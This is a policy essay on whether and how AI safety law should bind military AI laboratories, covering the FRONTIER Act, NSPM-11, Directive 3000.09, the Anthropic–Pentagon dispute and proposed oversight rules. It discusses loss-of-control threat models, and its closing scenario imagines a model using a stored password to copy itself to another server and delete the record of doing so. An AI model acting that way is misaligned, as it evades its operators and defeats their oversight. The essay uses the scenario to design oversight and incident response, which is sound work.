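Military secrecy would weaken some of these duties. If the company supplies the model under confidentiality rules for national security, it doesn't have to publish the report until it first releases the model without such rules, which may never happen. It must still send the report to the under secretary by the time it delivers the model, so at least one civilian official outside the Department of Defense would have the safety assessment, which the bill doesn't guarantee for the laboratory's model.

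The licensed verifiers would have a right to unredacted records. The company could place restrictions on them to protect trade secrets, but the verifiers would have to report any important limit on their access. The bill does not give them security clearances, so they might see how the company trained the model without seeing what the Air Force does with it.

The largest gap comes after delivery. The 72-hour reporting deadline starts when the company learns enough to believe an incident has happened. If the model misbehaves on a classified network, the Air Force has no duty to tell the company, and the company cannot report an incident it does not know about. The Air Force could also retrain the model on secret data. The company's safety framework has to cover only its own models, so the retrained version might fall outside it. In that case, the Air Force would be in the same position as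 its laboratory.

In theory, the Secretary of Commerce could interrupt the sale with an emergency order restricting a model's supply to particular customers or for particular uses. But the secretary would have to find a catastrophic risk that did not come from lawful federal activity, and would be acting against another member of the president's cabinet.

If the company built a targeting system solely for European armies, Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act would exclude both the system and its maker. The American bill is better on this point, because most military AI will probably come from companies, and a developer's safety practices affect every customer.

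States could not fill the bill's gaps, because it would bar them from imposing their own rules on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. The ban in the introduced bill is narrower but has no end date. State attorneys general could receive many of the reports and sue companies over violations, but states could not write stricter rules for the military's suppliers.

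### The rival proposals

Other federal proposals also focus on companies. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September that senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Those talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

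In October, Politico published a draft bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before it could block a dangerous model, and would not require evaluators to have a licence (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). After safety advocates objected, Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). On 19 November, three members of the House published an outline for another bipartisan bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

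Public debate has mostly been about who should audit companies, how easily the government can stop a model, and whether states keep their own laws. There has been little discussion of whether the Department of Defense should follow the same rules.

### Exclusions and exemption clauses

The Air Force laboratory would need an exemption from hazardous waste rules that the president signs, renews every year and reports to Congress. The FRONTIER Act's exclusion would require no one's approval and never expire, and Congress might never learn that the model existed.

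Defenders of exclusions can argue that defence ministries have their own rules for AI, and that even a request for an exemption may reveal a secret. But the public exemptions for Groom Lake never disclosed what the base burned, and a law could similarly let a president exempt a class of classified models without describing any of them.

Exemption clauses also produce evidence of whether a law obstructs the military. When GAO examined whether environmental law was obstructing training, it could count the military's requests for exemptions. An auditor examining whether AI safety rules obstructed a military laboratory would have no requests to count, because the laboratory never had to request an exemption.

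## The rules militaries set for their own AI

An Air Force laboratory that trains a frontier model has rules to follow even if civilian AI law does not cover it. But the president and the Department of Defense wrote nearly all of these rules and can rewrite or waive them.

### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

President Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024. An accompanying framework barred the armed forces and intelligence agencies from some uses of AI. They could not use it to remove people from the steps that inform and carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, or to track someone solely for exercising a constitutional right such as free speech. They could use AI to estimate the civilian casualties of a planned strike only if they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the results. Other risky uses required testing and monitoring, though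 an agency's own chief AI officer could waive these requirements.

President Donald Trump replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also rescinded the guidance associated with it, so the list of banned uses lasted about nineteen months. The new memorandum has four "pillars":

- **Adoption:** agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.
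- **Adaptation:** agencies should adapt commercial or open-source AI from a variety of suppliers, and may build their own where commercial products are unsuitable.
- **Assurance:** AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and no company may be able to disable a system that troops depend on, or change it materially without the government's approval.
- **Accountability:** agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads are responsible for seeing that they don't.

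Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described this as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

The public text does not mention nuclear weapons. Congress had declared in the defence act for fiscal 2025 that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders, but that statement of policy carries no penalty. The new duties are also vaguer than the old bans. An official can tell fairly easily whether anyone tested a casualty-estimating program, but "robustness" means performing adequately "under a variety of circumstances", which the agency can choose. Government lawyers know from the Nevada fallout ruling that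 this kind of discretion can help them in court.

NSPM-11 sets its strictest enforcement rules for companies. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with any company that repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies. An agency head may grant an exception for no more than a year, and must report it in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The exception closely resembles the exemption clauses in pollution law, but the rule it applies to protects the military from its suppliers. No comparable sign-off is required when a commander puts an unreliable model into service.

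The memorandum does order more safety work. It gave officials 90 days to write a policy for governing AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements, and 120 days to prepare standard testing methods and a joint strategy for managing risk. These documents could restore some of what NSM-25 required. The policy should match the rules for civilian agencies, but only "to the extent appropriate". The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" but doesn't use the term in its public orders. The term may appear in the classified annex, which was due in September.

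The closing clause of NSPM-11 states that the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. Presidents routinely end their orders this way, so the clause is not a sign of bad faith. But it means that neither a soldier injured by an untested system nor a campaign group that discovered a violation could sue under the memorandum. The Groom Lake workers, by contrast, could sue under a statute.

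### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The current public version is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has switched it on. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify what level is appropriate.

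Its main safeguard is a review by senior officials. Suppose the Navy wants an unmanned boat that finds and attacks enemy ships by itself. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the project before formal development begins. Senior officials must approve it again before the Navy puts the boat into service, after checking things such as testing, legal review and whether operators can understand it. Some weapons are exempt, including those that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles while an operator supervises. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

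Review by people outside the Navy is better than leaving the decision to the Navy, which wants the boat. But the reviewers all work under a defence secretary who may want it too, and none has the eight-year term that helps the director of Naval Reactors refuse an admiral.

NSPM-11 gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive. A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hasty revision could endanger American troops and their allies. He asked what the department would do to limit the risk if it shortened testing or reduced the role of human judgment. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions instead of a complete rewrite.

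The department does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 version seems to remain in force. Preparations to use these weapons have continued, and on 30 September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command.

The directive also covers only weapons, so it excludes software that recommends targets to a person who then orders the strike, even though that person may have little time to check the recommendation. Maven, the military's main targeting software, gathers and analyses images and other intelligence. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) quotes a sworn statement by the Pentagon's chief AI officer that a version of the chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven during the Iran war. American forces used "over 2,000 munitions" against 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

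That is one target about every three minutes. This pace shows why a human decision-maker is a weak safeguard unless a rule also gives that person enough time and information. The people approving strikes may still have been careful, since many teams could have worked at once and some may have studied their targets beforehand. In early tests, Maven identified tanks correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow.

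### The responsible-AI office

The Pentagon's broadest AI safety policy, Responsible AI, began with ethical principles in 2020, and in 2022 the department adopted a plan with 64 lines of work. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on 14 October 2026, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is supposed to write the guidance and oversee the programme, and the armed services and defence agencies are supposed to do most of the work.

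The CDAO also leads the department's adoption of AI. Officials told GAO that the office's Responsible AI Division was supposed to accelerate adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring, while also streamlining "policy/regulatory barriers". Testing can speed up adoption, since troops are more willing to use equipment they trust. But when a test suggests that the military should wait, the office has a reason to play down the result. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict when it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.

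The office has also lost rank. Its chief reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025, when the department assigned the office to the under secretary for research and engineering. In January 2026, a new strategy called for an "AI first" force. Under that strategy, Responsible AI, a programme meant to restrain how the military uses AI, now includes using models free of company usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

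Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reported that the Responsible AI Division had filled just three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The ten posts had included one for an AI ethicist. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), CDAO officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring. By April, 29 of the 64 lines of work were unfinished.

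The council that is supposed to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told the auditors that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for instance, struggled to learn what others were doing while it built its own oversight structure. The council has resumed meeting, but it has no charter that sets its duties or how often it meets, so it could stop meeting again.

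The auditors also surveyed ten services and agencies about one AI project each. Nine had created oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives less encouraging results for the projects themselves:

| Question about the project | Answers from ten respondents |
|---|---|
| Did any of its requirements match the Responsible AI principles? | Four reported none |
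| Had the office identified operational risks? | Six had, four had not |
| Will anyone continuously monitor the system's outputs? | Seven said yes, three did not know |

Ten projects cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February and probably had more, and the survey dates from the summer of 2025. But respondents described some practical obstacles that a stricter policy alone would not remove. A Marine Corps respondent said that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and an Air Force respondent complained that companies did not disclose enough about their models' data and design.

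GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address staffing. The department agreed to both recommendations by email, but GAO cannot make it carry them out. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out earlier AI recommendations that it had not completed. The Pentagon's weapons test office is no substitute, because GAO found that it too would struggle to oversee testing after its staff cuts.

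### What Congress has passed and proposed

Congress set some rules itself in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025. The act ordered the department to create a team to oversee AI models and write a common method for assessing them. It also called for security requirements for companies that supply AI, and required the department to notify Congress when it waives Directive 3000.09. A statute is harder to cancel than a memorandum, but the department assesses the models itself, and Congress mostly depends on the department's reports to know whether it has complied.

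The defence act for fiscal 2027 may add more rules. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by 15 October the House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. The Senate Appropriations Committee's November summary, *Defense, 2027*, still cited the Senate version by its bill number, so the two chambers had probably not finished the act.

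The Senate committee's text, which Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported on in July, contains new rules on AI and autonomous weapons, including a repository for AI incidents. The repository could be valuable because it would give auditors incidents to count, but a unit may prefer not to report an incident involving its own model. At the self-regulated nuclear plants, the operator's safety office never disclosed the harm to the public. The repository would work better if an outsider could compare its entries with the systems' logs.

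Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), is more detailed. It would cover "high-consequence" uses, including nuclear targeting, support for lethal strikes, cyber operations that reach outside the department's networks, and autonomous weapons. It would therefore cover software like Maven, which Directive 3000.09 does not.

Before the military could use such a system in a real operation, an official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve it in writing. The official would have to make sure the department had tested the system realistically, reviewed its legality, recorded its known failures, and given operators a way to override it or shut it down. The system would also need logs good enough for a later investigation.

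The Secretary of Defense would have to notify the two armed services committees 15 days before the first operational use of each *category* of high-consequence AI. In extraordinary circumstances, the Secretary could instead give notice, with an explanation, up to 48 hours afterwards. Requiring notice only by category leaves a large gap. The military has used Maven in targeting since at least 2019, so the department could argue that the first use of AI in targeting has already happened and that it owes no notice. Even if it did notify Congress about one new targeting system, it might not have to report a quite different one two years later. Requiring notice for each major system would avoid this problem.

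The bill also defines a "covered incident" broadly, to include theft of a model's weights, an attempt by a model to copy its own weights out, and deceptive behaviour that nobody had disclosed to the department. That last condition suggests that the bill is mainly meant to make companies report to the military. An independent body would still not hear about an accident inside a military laboratory unless another rule required it. The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 2 June, and parts of it could still become law through the annual defence act.

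Other senators introduced bills at around the same time, which Just Security compared:

| Sponsors | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Chris Coons and Jack Reed | Certification and testing of autonomous weapons that use AI |
| Adam Schiff | A clear chain of responsibility, and tests with a realistic civilian presence |
| Elissa Slotkin | Bans on certain uses, and error rates no higher than those of trained people |
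| Mark Kelly | Designs and training that help operators understand the weapon |
| Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton | A study of how AI affects the skills of military staff |

Slotkin's error-rate test is unusually specific, since examiners could give people and software the same images and count the mistakes. But the comparison found little guidance in any of the bills on what a successful test should show or how independent the testers should be. The department would probably check most of its own work. The FRONTIER Act would bring in outside auditors, but only for companies.

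### The Anthropic dispute

If public law does not restrict how the military uses AI, a company can try to do so by contract. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried this in 2026 with terms that barred the Department of Defense from using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

On 9 January Hegseth ordered the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove its two restrictions. The department then designated the company a supply chain risk, which excludes its products from defence work, and signed a contract with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI.

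The department argues that Congress and the president should decide what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier that can forbid a lawful use has a say in military policy that no voter gave it. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board made a similar objection to outside regulators in 1998, and the objection applies more strongly to a private company, which does not answer to the public. Troops may also lose a model when they need it most if a company can switch it off or alter it during a war. NSPM-11 later turned that concern into government policy.

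Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, and that mass surveillance at home threatens basic freedoms. In court it has also objected to the supply chain label, which punishes a company for the terms on which it offers its product. The government could have bought from someone else instead. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers supported Anthropic in court, as did employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity.

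On 25 September a federal appeals panel in the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the department in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. The department had relied on a 2018 law that lets agencies exclude risky products from their supply chains. The majority held that the department had ample support for finding that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk of the kind the law covers.

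Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company warned in its petition of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had not provided the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicted with a California federal court's decision on a parallel designation.

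The request was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. The prediction is based on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

Whoever wins, contracts look like a poor way to set safety rules for a military. The restrictions lasted only until the customer objected, and it could turn to a competitor. A company also has trouble checking how the military uses its model on a classified network. And if the designation stands, other suppliers have a strong reason not to ask for similar terms. The department's best argument, that elected officials should decide, supports having Congress write the restrictions rather than having none.

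### Britain and the United Nations

Britain also relies on an internal policy. The Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It applies throughout the ministry and covers office software as well as weapons. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. Project teams must assess ethical and safety risks throughout a system's life, and the riskiest proposals go to more senior officials or ministers.

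This gives each organisation a named person to hold responsible, which would have helped the American council that stopped meeting. But that person works for the organisation that wants the system, and the ministry can amend the policy without asking Parliament.

Britain has other safety bodies for physical accidents. If a driverless army vehicle were about to hit someone on a training range, an inspector from the Defence Safety Authority could probably stop the exercise. If it killed a soldier, the Health and Safety Executive could investigate and publicly censure the Ministry of Defence. Neither power is designed for an incident that stays inside a computer network, such as the theft of a model's weights.

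International rules are further off. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN arms meetings in Geneva for 13 years. In November 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of an agreement, without deciding what kind of agreement it would be. In November 2026 they decided to start developing rules, but again did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States has generally preferred nonbinding measures, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

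Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have little effect on an Air Force laboratory that trains a model to plan supply routes. The model is not a weapon, and the treaty talks do not cover how a military protects a model's weights or whom it tells when it loses control of the model.

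## What binding AI safety rules for a military would need

Neither a treaty on autonomous weapons nor the FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, is likely to bind an Air Force laboratory that trains a model to plan supply routes. To bind the laboratory, a legislature would have to write new rules. Pollution law is the obvious place to look for precedents, but those precedents are useful only if a military AI model is similar enough to a source of pollution such as a leaking fuel tank.

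### Where the comparison holds

The institutions behind military AI resemble those that built nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's AI office has the same conflict of interest as the old Atomic Energy Commission. Private companies run some government laboratories and supply most military models, so disputes over who is responsible are as likely as they were at the weapons plants. Harm can also spread beyond the base, because someone who steals a model's weights can use it against anyone, and a model that escapes onto other networks can damage computers far away.

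Secrecy may be a worse problem for military AI than it was at Hanford, where managers at least knew what was coming out of their stacks. Ashley Deeks, a law professor who has advised the National Security Council, calls this problem a "double black box" in a 2025 book and in the Just Security essay *The Double Black Box*. Outsiders cannot see how a security agency makes its decisions, and the agency's own officials cannot fully see how an AI system reached its advice.

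### Where it breaks down

In 1970 independent scientists discovered plutonium near Rocky Flats by testing soil outside the fence. The evidence of an AI accident is in computer logs instead. The laboratory keeps these logs and can delete them, and a model with enough access might alter them. Outsiders are therefore less likely to discover a problem on their own, which makes self-regulation harder to trust.

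AI also changes faster than a waste site. An inspector who visits a fuel depot once a year may still catch a slow leak, but a laboratory may retrain a model several times between visits. Someone can copy the model's weights in hours, and nobody can be sure of having found every copy.

The argument from expertise is also weaker for military AI. Managers of weapons plants could fairly say that they understood plutonium better than a state inspector did. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a few companies and that the government is trying to catch up (CNAS (2025)). A military laboratory therefore has a weaker claim to understand its own models best. But a civilian regulator also has to recruit from the companies that sell to the military.

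The victims may be foreigners with no member of Congress to appeal to, such as the patients and staff of a hospital abroad that loses its computers to a runaway American cyber tool. The families of Camp Lejeune, by contrast, could lobby Congress for decades until it let them sue.

Rivalry is probably the best reason to reject the comparison. Pollution is a by-product, so the Navy can stop leaking fuel without fighting less effectively. But a military may want a model because it can break into networks or act without supervision, and those abilities also make the model dangerous if it escapes control. A rule that reduces the danger may also weaken the weapon, which gives an advantage to a rival with no such rule. According to War on the Rocks, the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne has argued that the most responsible course may sometimes be to add no regulation beyond what the law already requires.

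The possibility that a rival has no outside regulator is a strong argument against one country limiting what its own models can do. It is a much weaker argument against requiring that country to test models, contain them, guard their weights and report accidents. A rival benefits when weights are stolen, and a model that evades its own operators is a poor weapon. The nuclear weapons plants also had a rival with no outside regulator, yet Hanford cut its iodine emissions without giving up plutonium production. Testing takes time, and a few weeks could matter in a war. An exemption clause can allow for that while requiring someone to decide that the delay matters in the particular case.

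Pollution law is a fair guide to who should oversee a military AI laboratory and what the laboratory should have to tell them. It helps little in deciding how capable the laboratory's models should be allowed to be. Regulators can limit radioactive iodine in curies, but nobody has an agreed measure of how close a model is to escaping control, so the first rules should probably require tests and reports instead of setting numerical limits.

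### Training and testing, but not combat

The rule should cover training, testing, containment, incidents, and the security of model weights. Containment means the barriers, such as isolated networks and limited permissions, that stop a model from acting where it isn't authorised to. The rule would leave the choice of targets and the use of force to the law of armed conflict, much as hazardous waste law excludes shells in use.

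The rule would not apply if an officer followed a supply model's advice and sent a convoy down a bad road. If the model copied itself to another server during the same operation, the officer could finish the operation, but the unit would have to report this. Some incidents will be hard to classify because a report on a model's behaviour may reveal the mission it was supporting, so the unit could leave out the mission's place and purpose until it was over.

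The best-known proposals for national security AI mostly regulate its use. *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (Deeks, 2023) suggests a law modelled on the one for covert action, which requires the president to approve secret operations abroad and report them to Congress. Before an agency used a high-risk AI tool, the president would sign an "AI Determination". It would describe the tool, name the agencies allowed to use it, and state that its use was necessary and lawful and that the benefits outweighed the risks. The president would have to tell certain committees of Congress about the determination soon afterwards, and later inform them of significant failures.

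*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) goes further, proposing that Congress ban AI from certain sensitive functions, such as domestic intelligence and criminal prosecution, until it passes a law approving a particular system. Officials who deliberately broke the ban could face prosecution. O'Keefe's main worry is that obedient AI systems could replace the soldiers and civil servants who might refuse an illegal order.

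Neither proposal would do much about the risks that arise while AI is being developed. Deeks's test covers tools that pose a significant risk to life, or that could seriously damage foreign or military relations if exposed, so a supply-planning model might be judged harmless. O'Keefe would approve testing and development in advance, so that agencies could build something to show Congress. That is reasonable if the aim is to stop a government from abusing AI, but thieves can steal a model, or it can escape, before anyone puts it to use.

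### Who must comply, and who can lift the rule

The law should follow the waiver that Congress wrote for hazardous waste in 1992, and name contractors too. The central clause could read:

> Each department, agency and instrumentality of the United States, and each contractor that operates a laboratory for one, shall comply with this Act. The United States waives its immunity from every report, inspection, order, injunction and civil penalty under this Act, whether the penalty is punitive or coercive.

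A second clause should require each agency to pay penalties from its own budget and bar contractors from charging theirs to the government. Critics may object to fines between federal agencies, as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board did, but the clause also permits orders and deadlines.

Each exemption should require the president's signature, as it does under pollution laws. It should name the model and the duty it lifts, and expire after six months instead of a year, because models change quickly. In an emergency, an exemption could take effect immediately, but the president would have to tell Congress within 48 hours, the deadline the War Powers Resolution sets for reporting that American forces have entered hostilities.

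The law should not exempt a military from keeping logs, guarding model weights or telling a cleared evaluator about an incident. For these duties, it should allow only a narrow exemption from public disclosure, like the one for Groom Lake.

Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, objects that the laws on covert action and war powers assume a separate event that the president can report, while an AI system that supports commanders may run day and night. Legislators might also lack the expertise to understand the reports they receive. Exempting a named model would avoid much of the first problem, because the president would not have to report each use, but disputes would remain over when a retrained model becomes a new one.

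### A cleared evaluator

Someone outside the laboratory has to test the model and read the logs. According to Patel, Deeks suggests a board of experts, perhaps modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes and has access to classified information. Patel calls this kind of oversight critical, but thinks the existing board would need a much wider mission and far more resources to cover national security AI. The board also proved easy to disable in January 2025, when President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, leaving one member and no quorum.

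O'Keefe would put the experts in a new office under Congress, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties, some shared staff, and secure computers for classified systems. The president could not remove the office's staff, but Congress could stop funding it, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s. The office also could not give orders to the Air Force, because it would be under Congress.

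The Commerce Department already has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In June, a House committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. O'Keefe warns Congress not to depend on the Commerce centre for information, because it is part of the executive branch.

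The best arrangement is probably for one body to investigate and another to issue orders. A board with security clearances would inspect, test and report, using technical staff from the Commerce Department's centre or its own. The Secretary of Commerce, who would already have emergency powers under the FRONTIER Act, would issue the orders. This division would also give the board's members a better chance of keeping legal protection from dismissal after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

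The Secretary of Defense would have 45 days to accept or reject each finding, the same deadline the Energy Secretary has for the Safety Board's recommendations. Even an accepted finding should stay open until the evaluator has retested the model. AI is easier than plutonium in this respect, since a new test may take days while a new ventilation system takes years.

The public should at least see how many findings the department has rejected and how many remain open. Patel points to the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance. Congress required officials to consider releasing the court's most important opinions, and the public has learned from them how some programmes work, even with parts blacked out. Officials could review findings about AI in a similar way and release them after removing details of missions and networks.

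The law should protect the board against vacancies by letting members serve until they are replaced, starting each term at swearing-in, and allowing senior staff to issue findings when there is no quorum. A finding only obliges the secretary to respond, which limits the power this gives unelected staff, though critics could fairly object to it.

### Reports, lawsuits and money

The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The under secretary would have to review every report from a developer but could ignore those from the public, and the bill gives people who report no protection from retaliation. At Hanford, a worker had to risk her security clearance to speak to a journalist. A military engineer should be able to take classified evidence to the evaluator without permission, and the law should treat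 revoking the engineer's clearance or transferring them in response as illegal retaliation. Federal law already protects service members who complain to Congress or an inspector general, so this would mainly add another lawful recipient with the skill to understand the complaint.

Other bills would create internal reports. The House's version of the annual defence bill includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to Just Security. In the U.S. Senate, Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would make AI companies report stolen model weights to the Pentagon within 72 hours and alarming model behaviour within seven days. The reports would go first to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also oversees the office that promotes AI. More usefully, the Secretary of Defense would have to tell the armed services committees about any incident within seven days,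 including any the department discovered itself. The evaluator should receive the same notice.

Lawsuits are harder to arrange because federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered a concrete injury or face one. A law could not let just anybody sue over a secret model, but an engineer who lost a job for reporting an incident could sue, and so could a city whose computers the model had damaged. To avoid the state secrets privilege, the law should let these plaintiffs enforce duties that a judge can check without seeing the model, such as answering a finding by a deadline.

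Foreign victims would need a separate way to get compensation. The Foreign Claims Act already lets the American armed forces pay people abroad for damage from noncombat activities, and Congress could state that this includes damage by an escaped model. But the military decides these claims itself, so the payments would probably do little to deter carelessness.

The laboratories should fund the evaluator that inspects them, through a charge on their AI spending. Patel suggests tying the budgets of oversight offices to an agency's AI spending and setting minimum staff levels. A 1 per cent charge on $1 billion of yearly spending would raise $10 million. The charge would raise more as the laboratories did more AI work, though a laboratory might try to classify some of its AI spending as something else.

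### Amending the FRONTIER Act

The bill probably refers to "interstate or foreign commerce" because Congress's power over private companies is limited. Congress needs no link to commerce to regulate the armed forces, because the Constitution gives it direct power over them. Six changes to the definitions would bring the laboratory under the bill.

| Term | Present meaning | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
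| Foundation model | Used or available in commerce | Add models that a defence agency or its contractor develops or uses |
| Frontier developer | An entity operating in commerce | Add federal agencies and contractors that run their laboratories |
| Large or very large developer | Minimum revenue and minimum AI spending | For an agency, count only the spending |
| Deploy | Make available to a third party in commerce | Add moving a model from a laboratory to a military unit |
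| Catastrophic risk | Leaves out lawful federal activity | Leave out only the intended effects of a lawful use of force |
| Loss of control | None given | A model exceeds the limits its operator set, and hides this or resists being stopped |

The first three changes would extend the rules to the laboratory and its model and take the laboratory's size into account. With $1 billion of AI spending over three years, the laboratory would count as a large frontier developer, so it would need a safety framework and a yearly audit. The evaluator could carry out the audit. The laboratory would send its reports to the evaluator and the under secretary instead of publishing them.

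The last definition matters because it determines when the reporting deadline starts. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has complained that several laws and bills mention loss of control although policymakers have no shared understanding of what it means. Its report *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) treats loss of control as a matter of degree. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also predicts that it will emerge gradually, and at level 5 of its severity scale, attempts to correct the system no longer work. If the legal definition required that level, reports would come too late to help. The wording in the table would cover much smaller incidents, so the evaluator would also receive some trivial reports.

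The bill makes the Commerce Secretary's emergency order the only way for any federal department, officer or employee to restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This clause was meant to protect companies from improvised government bans. If Congress changed only the definitions, so that the laboratory counted as a developer, the clause could be read to forbid an Air Force commander from switching off the Air Force's own model. The amendment should state that an agency may always stop a model it controls.

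### A loss of control, day by day

Suppose that the amended act is in force and the supply-planning model runs on the laboratory's classified network. An engineer discovers that the model, without being told to, has used a stored password to copy itself to a server at a transport command and deleted the record of doing so. Planners at the command have since retrained the copy and started using it.

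Gruetzemacher (2026) found that researchers have written a lot about preventing loss of control and very little about how to respond once it begins. The first response has to work before anyone knows what went wrong. The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that serves US security agencies, warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. It therefore recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before deployment.

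The table follows the incident from the engineer's discovery on day 0. It assumes that Congress has also passed Gillibrand's notice rule.

| Day | What happens | Source of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The laboratory disconnects both servers, saves the logs and tells planners to work by hand. The engineer alerts the evaluator. | Amendment |
| 1 | The evaluator's staff look for more copies. If lives are in imminent danger, the laboratory must also have told law enforcement. | Amendment; present bill |
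| 3 | The laboratory's incident report is due. The Commerce Secretary issues a provisional order confining the model to an isolated computer. | Present bill |
| 6 | Congress's commerce and judiciary committees receive the order, and so do the armed services committees. | Present bill; amendment for armed services |
| 7 | The Secretary of Defense must have told the armed services committees about the incident. | Gillibrand's bill |
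| 13 | The laboratory's time to request a hearing on the order ends. | Present bill |
| 30 | The evaluator reports that the model had access to passwords it did not need, and recommends removing them. | Amendment |
| 48 | The provisional order ends, unless a final order has replaced it. A final order lasts 90 days and is renewable. | Present bill |
| 75 | The Secretary of Defense must have accepted or rejected the finding. | Amendment |

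The order would automatically cover the version that the transport command retrained, because the bill extends emergency orders to modified models. This is a good way to deal with how quickly models can be copied. Pollution law has no similar provision, because a leaking tank can't be copied and modified the way a model can.

The transport command might object that it needs its version of the model for an evacuation the next morning. The law could copy the British exception for military operations but limit it to 48 hours. A commander who used the exception would have to sign the decision, send it to the evaluator and keep the model disconnected from other networks.

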